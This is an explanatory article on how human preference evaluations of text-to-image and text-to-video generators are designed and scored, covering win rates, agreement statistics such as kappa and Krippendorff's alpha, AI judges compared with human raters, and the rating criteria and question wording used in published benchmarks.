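# Human preference evaluation of image and video generators: rubrics, rater training and the reliability of votes

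## What is a human preference evaluation, and how is agreement between raters measured?

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators are programs that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a short film. A prompt has no single correct output, so researchers and companies often calculate rankings of generators from people's judgments. In a human preference evaluation, raters look at the outputs of different generators for the same prompts. They either pick the output they prefer or score each one on a criterion such as realism or prompt alignment, which is how well the output shows what the prompt asked for. Raters can be crowd workers paid by the task, volunteers or professionals. The rubric is the set of criteria, definitions and answer levels they have to apply.

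How much the ranking can be trusted depends a good deal on whether the raters agree. There are at least half a dozen measures of agreement, and they can give widely different values for the same votes.

### From a prompt to a ranking

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, trained an existing generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, to draw coloured shapes exactly as instructed, then ran a small evaluation to test whether people liked the results better. They split 400 prompts, 80 from each of five sets, across two comparisons, each between a model trained on the shapes and one trained without them. For every prompt, each model produced one image, starting from the same random noise.

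Suppose the prompt asks for three red circles to the left of two blue squares. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees the prompt and the two images, without the models' names and in a left-right order that the software shuffles separately for each rater. The rater picks the image they prefer given the prompt, or answers "tie". Three raters judge every pair. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If two raters choose the image from the shape-trained model and the third calls a tie, that model scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83, on this prompt.

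The average over all prompts is the model's win rate. Against the original generator, the shape-trained model reached 93.3% on the 40 prompts about shapes and 71.6% on the other 160. Some evaluators prefer the net win rate, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. With ties counted as half a win, 71.6% corresponds to a net win rate of 43.2 points.

A different 160 prompts would have given a somewhat different win rate. To estimate how different, Li and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 160 prompts at random from the original 160, with repeats allowed, recomputed the win rate, and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 65.9% to 77.1%, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the win. This range does not measure how much the result depended on the choice of the three raters, though each rater, taken alone, also favoured the shape-trained model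 on every set of prompts.

The win rate is enough to rank two generators. To rank dozens, many of which have never been compared on the same prompt, evaluators fit a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry, or compute Elo ratings as in chess, to give each generator a single strength score.

The question can also be narrower than "which do you prefer?" In *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), raters compared images on one dimension at a time (text alignment, perceptual quality or aesthetic quality) and chose "Image A", "Image B" or "Tie". For alignment, they got a checklist of what the prompt required and were told to ignore style.

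### Scoring one image at a time

The main alternative is absolute rating, in which the rater sees a single output and scores it. For *TerraVis* (2026), three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each image from 1 to 5 for how consistent it was with how the world works, or marked it "N/A" if the question did not apply. With five generators and 900 prompts, this produced 13,500 ratings. Researchers usually summarize such data with a mean opinion score, averaging the raters' scores for each image and then averaging over the images. The name comes from telecommunications, where engineers have long had listeners score the quality of telephone speech this way.

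*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each format. People find comparisons easier and tend to answer them more consistently, but a comparison only gives relative information. An image can win because it is good or because its opponent is bad, and the result means little once the opponent is obsolete. Absolute scores can in principle be compared with scores from another study or another year, but they are noisier because each rater has to decide alone what a 3 is.

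Otani and colleagues chose absolute rating for that reason, and researchers still use their two scales. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026), for example, used a fidelity scale from "Looks like an AI-generated photo" to "Looks like a real photo" and an alignment scale from "Does not match at all" to "Matches exactly".

### Why people are still asked

Human ratings are slow and cost money. The two standard automatic alternatives at the start of the 2020s were FID and CLIPScore. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) passes a large set of generated images and a large set of real ones through a neural network and measures how far apart the two sets are in the network's features, so a lower score is better. CLIPScore uses another network, CLIP, to compute how similar an image is to its caption.

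In 2023 Otani and colleagues compared both with human ratings. Four generators each made images for 1,000 captions from the COCO photo collection, and three raters scored every image, along with the captions' original photographs. The generators are long obsolete, so the table is useful only for showing how its columns disagree.

| Source of images | Fidelity, raters (1–5) | FID (lower is better) | Alignment, raters (1–5) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
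|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 32.19 | 4.35 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 39.80 | 2.96 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 | 3.55 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 | 3.73 | 0.82 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | – | 4.78 | 0.76 |

FID ranked CogView2 first and GLIDE last, while raters ranked CogView2 third and GLIDE second. CLIPScore ranked LAFITE above the real photographs. LAFITE's training objective included CLIP, so a high CLIPScore was almost guaranteed whatever its pictures looked like.

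Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, still call FID and CLIP-based alignment "increasingly insufficient", but human raters now have a more serious competitor than they did in 2023. Vision-language models take in images and text and can answer the same questions as raters. Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, had three people and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same images on four criteria. They measured how well each person's scores followed the average of the other two people's, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. People reached 0.68 overall and the model 0.72. On visual flaws such as warped edges, extra limbs and gibberish lettering, the correlation was higher for people (0.64) than for the model (0.59), and the model was too lenient.

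By that measure, an automatic judge is about as good as one more rater. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result for automatic judges. On its text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro chose the image that most raters preferred 74.4% of the time and GPT-5 did so 70.5% of the time. ImageReward, a 2023 model trained to predict human votes, scored 54.0%, barely better than chance. The human raters agreed with each other on 95.3% of the pairs. The gap is partly due to how the pairs were chosen. Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which the raters were far apart or undecided, which raises the human agreement rate. They also removed pairs on which nearly all of nine AI judges agreed, which makes the test harder for AI judges.

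Most other comparisons fall between these two. In *AVENUE* (2026), 13 raters who judged edited video with sound agreed with one another on 71.1% of pairs, and the main automatic judge agreed with them on 67.0%. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between its judge and the combined labels of several raters, with weaker agreement on images that contain text.

Some researchers already use a model in place of human raters. All the preference results in the main text of *Draw and Tell* (2026), for example, come from Claude Opus 5.5. The risk lies more in the direction of the judge's error than in its size, because adding more images does not average out an error that consistently favors one method. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways of getting better pictures, which are training the generator further and generating 16 images and letting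 a vision-language model pick the best. Three vision-language judges all passed far more of the wrong images from the pick-the-best method than from further training, so they found a smaller gap between the methods than people did.

### What published studies disclose

A human evaluation can serve as the standard for checking an automatic judge only if readers know how it was done. Two surveys of the literature found that readers mostly could not tell how evaluations were done.

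Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 text-to-image papers, most of them from the main computer vision conferences of 2017 to 2022. Seventeen used only automatic measures, and 20 included a human evaluation. Of those 20, ten had people choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used numeric scores. Eighteen of the 20 reported the number of images or prompts judged, 11 the number of raters, and only 4 the number of ratings per image. Five described the instructions, and none reported any measure of agreement between raters.

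In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found much the same in 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Forty-four used only automatic measures. Of the rest, nearly 70% relied on comparisons, while 17 used three-point or five-point scales. Most recruited their own raters instead of using a crowdsourcing platform, but only eight trained them with instructions or examples, and two checked whether raters agreed.

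If three people rate each image and a paper reports only their average, a reader cannot tell whether the raters agreed or whether their ratings were random and happened to lean one way. Papers from 2025 and 2026 often report agreement, but they use so many different statistics that comparing two papers takes some care.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs of raters. Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance, so two people who toss a coin for every pair of images will agree half the time on average.

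Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Cohen's version calculates p_e from how often each rater uses each label. If one rater picks the left image 60% of the time and the other picks it 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

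For a real case, take the 20 professional designers whom Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, asked to choose between pairs of app screens. On average two designers agreed on 62.4% of the two-way choices. Chance gives 50%, so

κ = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.124 / 0.5 = 0.248

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The designers' kappa of 0.248 can be read as if they shared a verdict on about a quarter of the pairs and tossed coins over the rest, since 0.248 + 0.752 × 0.5 = 0.624. Reporting only that they agreed on nearly two thirds of the pairs makes their agreement sound stronger.

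Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is calculated by pooling all raters' labels, squaring each label's share of the total, and adding the squares.

### What ties do to the number

Li and colleagues collected votes from three people on the same 400 pairs of images, and the measured agreement depends on how ties are treated. When two raters both picked an image, they picked the same one 83.8% of the time. If "tie" counts as a third possible answer, raw agreement falls to 75.6% and Fleiss's kappa is 0.49.

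The drop from 83.8% to 75.6% looks modest because ties were rare. Raters largely agreed on which image was better, but rarely on when two images were equally good. Across the three pairings of raters, at least one rater called a tie in 143 cases, and both did in only 21 of those. The 83.8% figure excludes every case where either rater called a tie, so it measures agreement only when both raters chose a better image.

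Kappa is lower still because chance agreement was high. An observed agreement of 75.6% and a kappa of 0.49 imply a chance agreement of about 52%, compared with a third if raters had used the three labels equally. Raters seldom used "tie" and favoured the shape-trained models by a wide margin, so two people voting at random in those proportions would often agree.

In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), raters judged which of two images expressed a given value more strongly. They agreed on only 54% of pairs, less than the designers did, but their kappa was higher, at 0.30. Raters could also answer "About the same", and often did, so chance agreement was only about 34%. Ranking these two studies by raw agreement would put them in the wrong order if the aim is to compare agreement beyond chance.

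### Krippendorff's alpha and the type of scale

Both kappas, in their basic form, treat every disagreement as equally bad. That suits a choice between A and B, but on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a much smaller dispute than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this. As *CWF* (2026), a study of popular science writing, gives the formula, it is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average distance between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the pool of ratings across all items. Alpha is 1 if raters never differ over the same image, and 0 if they differ over the same image as much as ratings differ in general. The formula works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each crowd worker sees only part of the material.

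The analyst has to choose the distance. A nominal distance is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others. An interval distance is the squared difference between the scores. An ordinal distance, the common choice for rating scales, depends on how many of the ratings lie between the two scores. An invented example with four images and two raters shows what is at stake:

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
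|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

The raters give the same score to one of the four images and are one point apart on the others. With the interval distance, D_o is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the eight in the table averages 4.82, which is D_e, so alpha is 1 − 0.75/4.82 = 0.84. With the nominal distance, D_o is still 0.75, because the raters disagree on three of the four images, but D_e is only 0.82. Alpha for the same eight scores is then 0.09, which indicates almost no agreement beyond chance.

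In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. They were unanimous on 55.8% of the items, and ordinal alpha was 0.687. Fleiss's kappa was lower because it counts a 1 and a 2 as complete disagreement. A kappa in one paper and an alpha in another can therefore differ because they treat the distance between scores differently, even if the raters agree equally well.

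Agreement also depends on how many answers raters can choose from. When the designers in *DesignPref* had to say whether the better screen was slightly or much better, which gave them four labels instead of two, their raw agreement fell from 62.4% to 38.6% and their kappa from 0.248 to 0.114. The extra labels gave them more ways to disagree, even though their taste had not changed.

For this reason, fixed thresholds are awkward. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), on AI-written text, sets the minimum acceptable alpha at 0.67. Its experts passed with 0.72 on a yes-or-no question but just missed with 0.65 on a three-way label, which the paper attributes partly to the extra category. Ratings of generated images are often below 0.67. Otani's raters reached 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment on the COCO captions. The raters for *TerraVis* reached 0.686 on one set of prompts and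 0.513 on another, which the paper describes as a high level of agreement, although only the first figure meets the 0.67 minimum.

Alpha also depends on how much the images differ from each other, and this may matter more as generators improve. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found an alpha between 0.67 and 0.78 on ordinary text-to-image prompts for nine of the ten generators, but only 0.52 for GPT-Image-1. GPT-Image-1 was the best generator in the test, with an average score of 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1. When nearly all scores are close to the maximum, D_e is small, so even minor differences between raters are large relative to it. Excellent images may also be harder to tell apart. Alpha alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

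### Near misses, rankings and averages

Some papers report "within one point" agreement, the share of items on which the raters' scores differ by at most one point. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports both this measure and alpha for two trial rounds of 30 videos each, in which trained raters used five-point scales. Agreement within one point ranged from 80% to 97%, and alpha from 0.78 to 0.92.

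Agreement within one point is easy to understand, but it is also easy to score well on. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random land within one point of each other 52% of the time, and two who use only 3 and 4 always do. In the first trial, visual quality and text alignment both had 93.3% agreement within one point, but their alphas were 0.92 and 0.83. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* uses a similar measure, the average gap between two raters in scale points, which has the same weakness.

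When raters rank several outputs, the usual statistic is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of outputs that two raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. In *GENFIG1* (2026), nine researchers ranked six candidate figures for each of 106 scientific papers, with two or three rankings per paper. Tau-b between them was 0.50, which means that, ignoring ties, two raters put about three in four pairs in the same order. Tau can also measure how well automatic judges agree with people. In *AVENUE*, it was 0.546 between people and 0.353 between the main judge and people. That gap is wider than one would expect from the 71.1% and 67.0% in the same study.

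These statistics all describe how one rater compares with another, but an evaluation's results usually rest on an average over several raters, which can be steady even when individuals are not. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) reports the intraclass correlation for 12 people who each rated the same 30 images. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the images and not from the raters. It was 0.784 for a single rater and 0.978 for the average of all 12. Modest agreement between individuals is therefore not in itself a reason to discard an evaluation, provided there are enough raters.

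### Agreement on the wrong thing

Agreement statistics measure reliability, which is whether different raters give the same answer. They don't measure validity, which is whether the answer reflects what the evaluator meant to measure. If raters asked about prompt alignment all chose the prettier picture, their kappa would be high, but their votes would measure beauty instead of alignment.

The clearest recent examples of raters agreeing with each other but not with people involve AI judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the rubric for a panel of five language models that grade text made the models agree more with each other, but no more with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the automatic judges agreed with one another on 74% of the image pairs (kappa 0.55), compared with 54% (kappa 0.30) for the human raters. But the judges' majority verdict matched the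 human majority verdict with a kappa of just 0.15. Most of the difference came from how rarely the judges called two images about the same. Their majority did so in 5 of the 60 pairs, while the human majority did so in 30. When the human majority did pick an image, the judges' majority picked the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

Human raters can have the same problem, and it is harder to detect in them because there is often no higher authority to compare them with. Evaluators can, however, include some items whose answer is known. Otani's study did this with real photographs. Raters gave them 4.49 for fidelity, far above any generator, which is good evidence that the question about realism did measure realism. The shape prompts of Li and colleagues offer a similar check because a program can count circles and squares, although no such program exists for a prompt that asks for a melancholy harbour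 at dusk. By the program's count, the shape-trained model followed its instructions in full on 28.3% of a large set of shape tasks, against 2.8% for the original. The raters, who did not know the program's results, gave the same model a 93.3% win rate on shape prompts.

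## Which criteria are raters given?

Evaluators usually divide quality into several criteria and ask raters about each one separately, because raters can disagree about what "better" means. If a prompt calls for a red bicycle against a blue door, one generator might draw a superb green bicycle and another a dull red one. Two raters may see the same things in both pictures and still pick different winners, since one cares more about how the picture looks and the other about whether it matches the prompt.

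Raters can prefer different image generators on different criteria. In Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024), Midjourney v6 came first for visual appeal, while Google's Imagen 3 came first for prompt alignment and overall preference. This split is good evidence that raters did not treat the three criteria as the same question.

### Five questions about an image

Google's evaluators tested five aspects of quality, each in a separate set of studies, so that a rater's view of one aspect would not influence their answer about another.

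| Aspect | What the rater sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | The prompt and two images | "Choose which image you would prefer to see if you were using this tool" |
| Prompt alignment | The prompt and two images | "which image better captures the intent of the prompt?" |
| Visual appeal | Two images, no prompt | "Which image is more appealing to you?" |
| Detailed alignment | Two images and a reference photograph | Which image's content is closer to the photograph's |
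| Counting | One image | How many objects of a named kind are in the image |

The question about overall preference deliberately lets raters decide which qualities matter for each prompt. They imagine using a tool that makes pictures from prompts and choose as a real user would, or answer "I am indifferent". Of the five questions, this one probably comes closest to measuring what users would choose, but its votes are hard to learn from because they don't show whether the rater was thinking of accuracy, colour or an extra finger.

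Raters judging prompt alignment were told to ignore defects and poor image quality, and to ignore style unless the prompt mentioned one. If the prompt asked for a red bicycle, they should therefore prefer a blurry red bicycle to a sharp green one.

For visual appeal, the evaluators hid the prompt instead of just telling raters to ignore how well the image matched it. A rater who has just read "red bicycle" can hardly look at a green one without noticing the mistake, and an instruction to ignore it relies on the rater's self-discipline. The drawback of hiding the prompt is that a generator can win by drawing something prettier than what the user requested, or lose by faithfully following a prompt for, say, a badly lit passport photo. A score for visual appeal therefore needs an alignment score next to it.

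Detailed alignment needed a different format because the prompts were long. They averaged 136 words and came from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with detailed written descriptions. In pilot studies, the evaluators tried the ordinary alignment question and found that checking two images against so much text was too hard and tedious for raters. They instead showed raters the photograph that each prompt described. Raters were told to compare the generated images with the photograph by looking at the objects, their positions and their orientation, and to ignore style, photographic technique and image quality.

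Raters compare each output with the photograph instead of reading its description, which makes their judgments somewhat less accurate because a photograph contains things that its description omits. If the description does not say which way a dog is facing, a generator that shows it facing the other way has followed the prompt perfectly and may still lose. Descriptions this long should leave fewer such gaps than short ones, and both generators in a comparison face the same gaps, so the gaps probably add more noise than bias.

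Counting is the only one of the five aspects that doesn't involve a comparison. The rater reports how many objects, such as cookies, are in the image, and the evaluators check the number against the prompt, which asked for between one and ten. The best generator in 2024 was right 58.6% of the time. Unlike a score from 1 to 5, a count means the same thing to every rater. Raters don't have to judge whether the image is good, so counting is about as objective as a criterion can be, but few qualities of a picture can be counted.

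### Video adds motion

Most of the additional criteria for video concern movement. In *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on its own video generator, raters compared two videos for the same prompt and picked a winner on each of these:

- **Text alignment:** which video follows the prompt more closely. Raters also gave a reason, either subject match (the subject's appearance, the background, lighting and style) or motion match (the movements described).
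- **Frame consistency:** whether things keep their shape and identity over time. Objects that morph, blur or pop in and out of existence count against a video. A hard case is an object that passes behind another and has to come out looking the same.
- **Motion completeness:** which video contains more motion.
- **Motion naturalness:** whether limbs, faces and falling objects move as they would in reality.
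- **Overall quality:** which video is better when the rater balances frame consistency, motion completeness and motion naturalness.
- **Realness:** which video looks more like real footage. For a prompt about a dragon, this means a clip from a film with a realistic style.
- **Aesthetics:** which video has the more interesting content and the more pleasing light, colour and camera effects.

On motion completeness, the video with more movement wins, even if the movement is distorted, too fast or unnatural. The reason is that a generator could do well on the other two motion criteria by producing no movement. A panda that sits frozen at a piano, for example, has perfect frame consistency and makes no unnatural movements. Meta's researchers describe this as a real failure, most likely with unusual subjects or activities that are rare in the training data. The result is a still picture, or a scene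 in which only the camera moves.

A separate criterion for the amount of motion, such as motion completeness, exposes videos with too little movement. It works only if raters ignore how the motion looks, since otherwise a loss could mean either too little movement or ugly movement. A video can therefore win on motion completeness even if its motion looks bad. Movie Gen lost to a rival, Kling 1.5, on this criterion but beat it on frame consistency, and Meta's researchers concluded that Kling occasionally produced large, distorted movements.

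"Overall quality" is also narrower than it sounds. Meta defines it as a summary of the three motion criteria, which excludes prompt alignment and beauty. It is not comparable with Google's "overall preference", but readers can't tell this from the two headline numbers alone.

Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of 89 video papers found human evaluations ranging from a single question about preference to 16 separate metrics, proposed a standard list of six criteria in 2024 as part of a protocol they named T2VHE. Each criterion consists of a question and two or three "reference perspectives", which are the points a rater should consider. The two lists divide up much the same ground differently:

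| What raters judge | Movie Gen | T2VHE |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Text alignment | Text alignment |
| Stability over time | Frame consistency | Temporal quality |
| Amount of motion | Motion completeness | Part of motion quality |
| Naturalness of motion | Motion naturalness | Part of motion quality |
| Realism | Realness | Part of video quality |
| Beauty | Aesthetics | Part of video quality |
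| Toxic, unfair or biased content | – | Ethical robustness |
| Summary verdict | Overall quality (motion criteria only) | Human preference |

Zhang and colleagues classify video quality, temporal quality, motion quality and text alignment as objective criteria, and ethical robustness and human preference as subjective ones. Raters must stick to the reference perspectives when judging the objective criteria, but may rely on their own interpretation for the subjective ones.

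The labels describe how raters should work more than they describe the criteria. Video quality is labelled objective, yet raters are asked which video is "more realistic and aesthetically pleasing", and one of the perspectives they consider is artistic beauty. The question also combines two judgments, and raters get no guidance on which should decide when one video is more realistic and the other more beautiful. Movie Gen's raters judged realness and aesthetics separately, and Meta collected six votes on each, instead of the three it used for the other criteria, because it considered these two more subjective.

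Ethical robustness was a new criterion, as none of the human evaluations in the survey included an ethical one. For many pairs, such as two videos of a kettle boiling, raters can't sensibly judge which one "demonstrates higher ethical standards and fairness", so any useful information has to come from prompts about people.

### When two people read one criterion differently

Each of these criteria is a sentence or two long, and raters have to decide for themselves what it leaves unspecified. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much two careful readers can differ.

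The researchers held workshops with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The participants discussed images of six objects, including the guide cane, the Kasavu saree (white with a gold border) and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat. They said whether each image could represent the object in public, and what a proper depiction must include. The researchers used these answers to write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

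The rubric for the guide cane has seven criteria. The cane must be a stick about five feet long, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It must not be deformed, be a wooden walking stick, have a curved handle or have decorative stripes like a candy cane.

Two members of the research team then applied the rubrics to 50 generated images of each object. One had run the workshops and the other had not dealt with the participants. For the guide cane, they agreed on the final verdict for only 64% of the images. One cause of disagreement was the criterion that the body "must have sections that are a white color". Its author meant that any white section was enough, but the second rater took the plural literally and looked for at least two. The two raters agreed on this criterion for 88% of the images, and Johnson and colleagues point out that "at least one section" would have prevented the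 misunderstanding.

That correction would not have fixed the rubric. The white sections caused disagreement on six of the 50 images, but the final verdicts differed on 18, so at least 12 of those differences must have come from other criteria. The researchers mention that the two readers also differed on whether a pattern was "too decorative."

Vague wording caused more disagreement than the plural did. The rubric for the saree ruled out "heavy embellishment", and the two readers agreed on this criterion for just 58% of the images. The workshop participants had been happy with a decorated gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The reader who had run the workshop remembered this, but the other had only the written criterion and rejected any embellishment. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving raters example images and guidance on borderline cases. Zhang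 and colleagues similarly blamed untrained raters' poor answers mainly on idiosyncratic readings of the definitions.

The two readers still agreed on the final verdict for 94% of the saree images, probably because so few passed (12% by the first reader's count) that a dispute about embellishment seldom changed the outcome. They agreed on all of the racing boat images because neither reader passed any. An evaluator who looked only at the final verdicts would have concluded that the saree rubric was clear, so it is worth calculating agreement for each criterion.

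Participants' verdicts conflicted on about a third of the workshop images, and the researchers left some criteria out of the rubrics because participants disagreed about them. For example, several images showed guide canes with red reflective tape, which often signals that the user is both deaf and blind. Participants could not agree on whether such a cane was a suitable representation, so the researchers left the tape out. Dropping disputed criteria makes a rubric easier to apply consistently, but the researchers acknowledge that it can also favour the dominant view within a community.

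The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o, write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille, required a screen "for visual feedback", which is of no use to a blind person. Raters applying that criterion could agree almost perfectly while marking down the better images.

### Longer checklists

Two benchmarks from 2026 divide quality much more finely. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from five headings: quality, aesthetics, alignment, real-world fidelity and creative generation. Li, Hu and colleagues worked with professional artists to split these into 23 abilities and then 56 facets, each with its own question. On each facet, an image scores 0 for a clear defect, 1 for no defect or 2 for exceptional execution, or is marked "N/A".

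Much of the added detail concerns work that people now use generators for, such as posters and packaging. Lettering alone has four facets:

- whether the text is legible and free of misspellings and garbled characters
- whether spacing, margins and alignment look professional
- whether the font is the one the prompt specified
- whether the text is correct in the target language, if the prompt calls for a translation

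A poster or advertisement should have a clear information hierarchy (a viewer can tell at a glance what to read first), effective visual guidance and a professional layout. A product design should have a sensible grip and a structure that would hold together. Game icons should be recognizable and usable.

Eighty annotators with art-school degrees applied this checklist, and at least three scored each image. Their labels, on more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs, were used to train a judge model, which produced the benchmark's published scores. In those scores, the 18 generators differed most in the accuracy of their lettering. The variance between generators was more than 11 times as large for creative generation as for quality. If the judge model scores accurately, a rubric that covers only sharpness, beauty and prompt alignment would miss a good part of what distinguishes generators in 2026.

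Adding facets does not necessarily make the questions clearer. Li, Hu and colleagues describe each of their facets as "atomic and unambiguous", but the one for anatomy covers both whether the bones and limbs are right and whether the skin has visible pores, so a well-proportioned face with waxy skin could get a 0 or a 1. "Professional layout" is about as open to interpretation as "heavy embellishment".

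Asking separate questions also doesn't guarantee that raters will judge each aspect separately. To check the judge model, senior reviewers rated images from 1 to 10 under each of the five headings. The generators' overall averages ranged from 2.4 to 9.1, but for 17 of the 18 generators, the averages for the five headings were within 0.7 points of each other. Perhaps good generators are good at everything. The halo effect, in which a favourable general impression raises the score on every specific question, could also produce this pattern. If the same reviewer gives all five scores, it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right. Testing each aspect in its own study, as Google did, makes a halo effect less likely.

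*VGA-Bench* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 52 criteria for video. Thirty-one fall under "generation quality", which covers consistency with the prompt, realism and basic technical quality. Some of these are specific, such as whether smoke moves like smoke, whether solid objects collide plausibly, and whether the video is in slow motion if the prompt specifies it. Another ten are aesthetic scores from 0 to 10 for qualities such as composition, lighting, facial expression and costume.

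The remaining 11 are tags, which raters assign without judging quality. They record whether the light is hard or soft, or whether the shot is a close-up or a wide shot, and the evaluators can then check the tags against the prompt. As in Google's counting task, raters answer fairly factual questions, here about aspects of style.

Jiang and colleagues also tell raters to score only what the prompt explicitly mentions. Raters judge composition if the prompt says something like "composed using the rule of thirds", and otherwise they skip it. This spares them from guessing what the user would have wanted. But a video full of frozen faces isn't marked down on expression if the prompt did not mention expressions, even though a viewer would notice the faces first.

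As with Qwen-Image-Bench, the generators' published scores come from models trained on the human labels. A small survey suggests that averaging these scores does not reproduce how people judge beauty. Forty people without professional training ranked videos from 12 generators by how well they reflected the beauty described in the prompt. Their first choice matched the benchmark's in 10% of cases, close to chance, although the top threes overlapped by 70%. The trained models may have made mistakes, or the average of ten aesthetic scores may not be what people mean by beauty.

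### What the criteria leave out

Neither Google's nor Meta's list has a separate question on originality. The closest criterion is "interesting and compelling content", which counts towards aesthetics in Movie Gen. T2VHE includes originality as one of three perspectives under human preference, alongside emotional and intellectual impact and personal taste, so readers cannot tell from the votes how much originality mattered. Qwen-Image-Bench has a facet for imagination, but it applies to combinations of "novel or surreal elements", so raters can use it to reward an inventive answer to a strange prompt but not a fresh treatment of an ordinary one.

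Raters usually see one or two outputs at a time, so they can't judge how varied a generator's outputs are. Someone looking at an attractive picture of a lighthouse at sunset can't tell if the generator draws every lighthouse at sunset and from the same angle.

Social bias is also hard to judge from a single image. One facet in Qwen-Image-Bench is whether an image avoids automatically linking a gender to a profession. One picture of a male surgeon is no evidence of such a link, but a hundred in a row would be. All 18 generators scored close to 60 out of 100 on fairness, the value the benchmark assigns to a plain pass. Li, Hu and colleagues attribute this to developers' similar efforts to align their models with social values, but the scores would also look like this if a single image could hardly fail. The facet may work for stereotypes visible in one picture, but to find the rest, raters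 or evaluators would have to look at many outputs for the same prompt together.

Most lists omit fitness for a use because the raters do not know the use. Google's raters imagined that they were using an image tool, but not what for. The same picture can be excellent as a desktop background and useless as a book cover because it leaves no room for the title. The design facets in Qwen-Image-Bench partly address fitness for a use, as do the rubrics of Johnson and colleagues, whose participants repeatedly considered whether the object in the picture would work. Blind participants considered how one would hold the cane and whether the braille could be read by touch. Participants from Tamil Nadu looked for the leather straps on a Mridangam drum because players use them to tune it. An ordinary crowd worker is unlikely to have the knowledge these criteria require, and one who has never used a guide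 cane may see nothing wrong with a curved handle.

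## How much do question wording and answer format change the result?

Even when the criteria are settled, the wording of the questions and the answers offered can change how much raters agree, and occasionally which generator wins. The best controlled comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and one from October 2026 tests the effect of offering a tie option.

### Two wordings of one scale

In a 2023 pilot, Otani and colleagues tested two wordings on 200 image-caption pairs, half with real photographs and half with images from Stable Diffusion. Crowd workers rated each image from 1 to 5 for fidelity and for alignment with the caption. One form asked about general quality for the fidelity rating and used standard five-point labels. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and its alignment labels described how closely the image matched the caption, from "Does not match at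 all" through "Has a few minor discrepancies" to "Matches exactly".

Krippendorff's alpha for alignment was 0.07 with the stock labels, barely above chance, and 0.26 with the specific wording. For fidelity, it was 0.18 with the stock labels and 0.39 with the specific wording.

The alignment result is easier to interpret, because raters judged the same thing under both wordings. The fidelity question changed from quality to realism, which has a correct answer for the 100 real photographs. Quality doesn't, since a real photo can be blurred or dull. Part of the gain may therefore come from asking an easier question. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that people agree any better on how good a picture is.

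In their main study, Otani and colleagues also gave raters worked examples. In one, the picture matched its caption except that the cat was not sitting on the keyboard, and raters were instructed to answer "Has a few minor discrepancies". A rater could reasonably consider the misplaced cat a serious failure, but the example makes it likely that all raters will choose the same answer.

Careful wording helps, but agreement between raters still depends on the prompts. The same questions produced alphas above 0.4 on the COCO captions but only 0.13 for fidelity and 0.19 for alignment on DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately awkward prompts with long text, rare words and misspellings.

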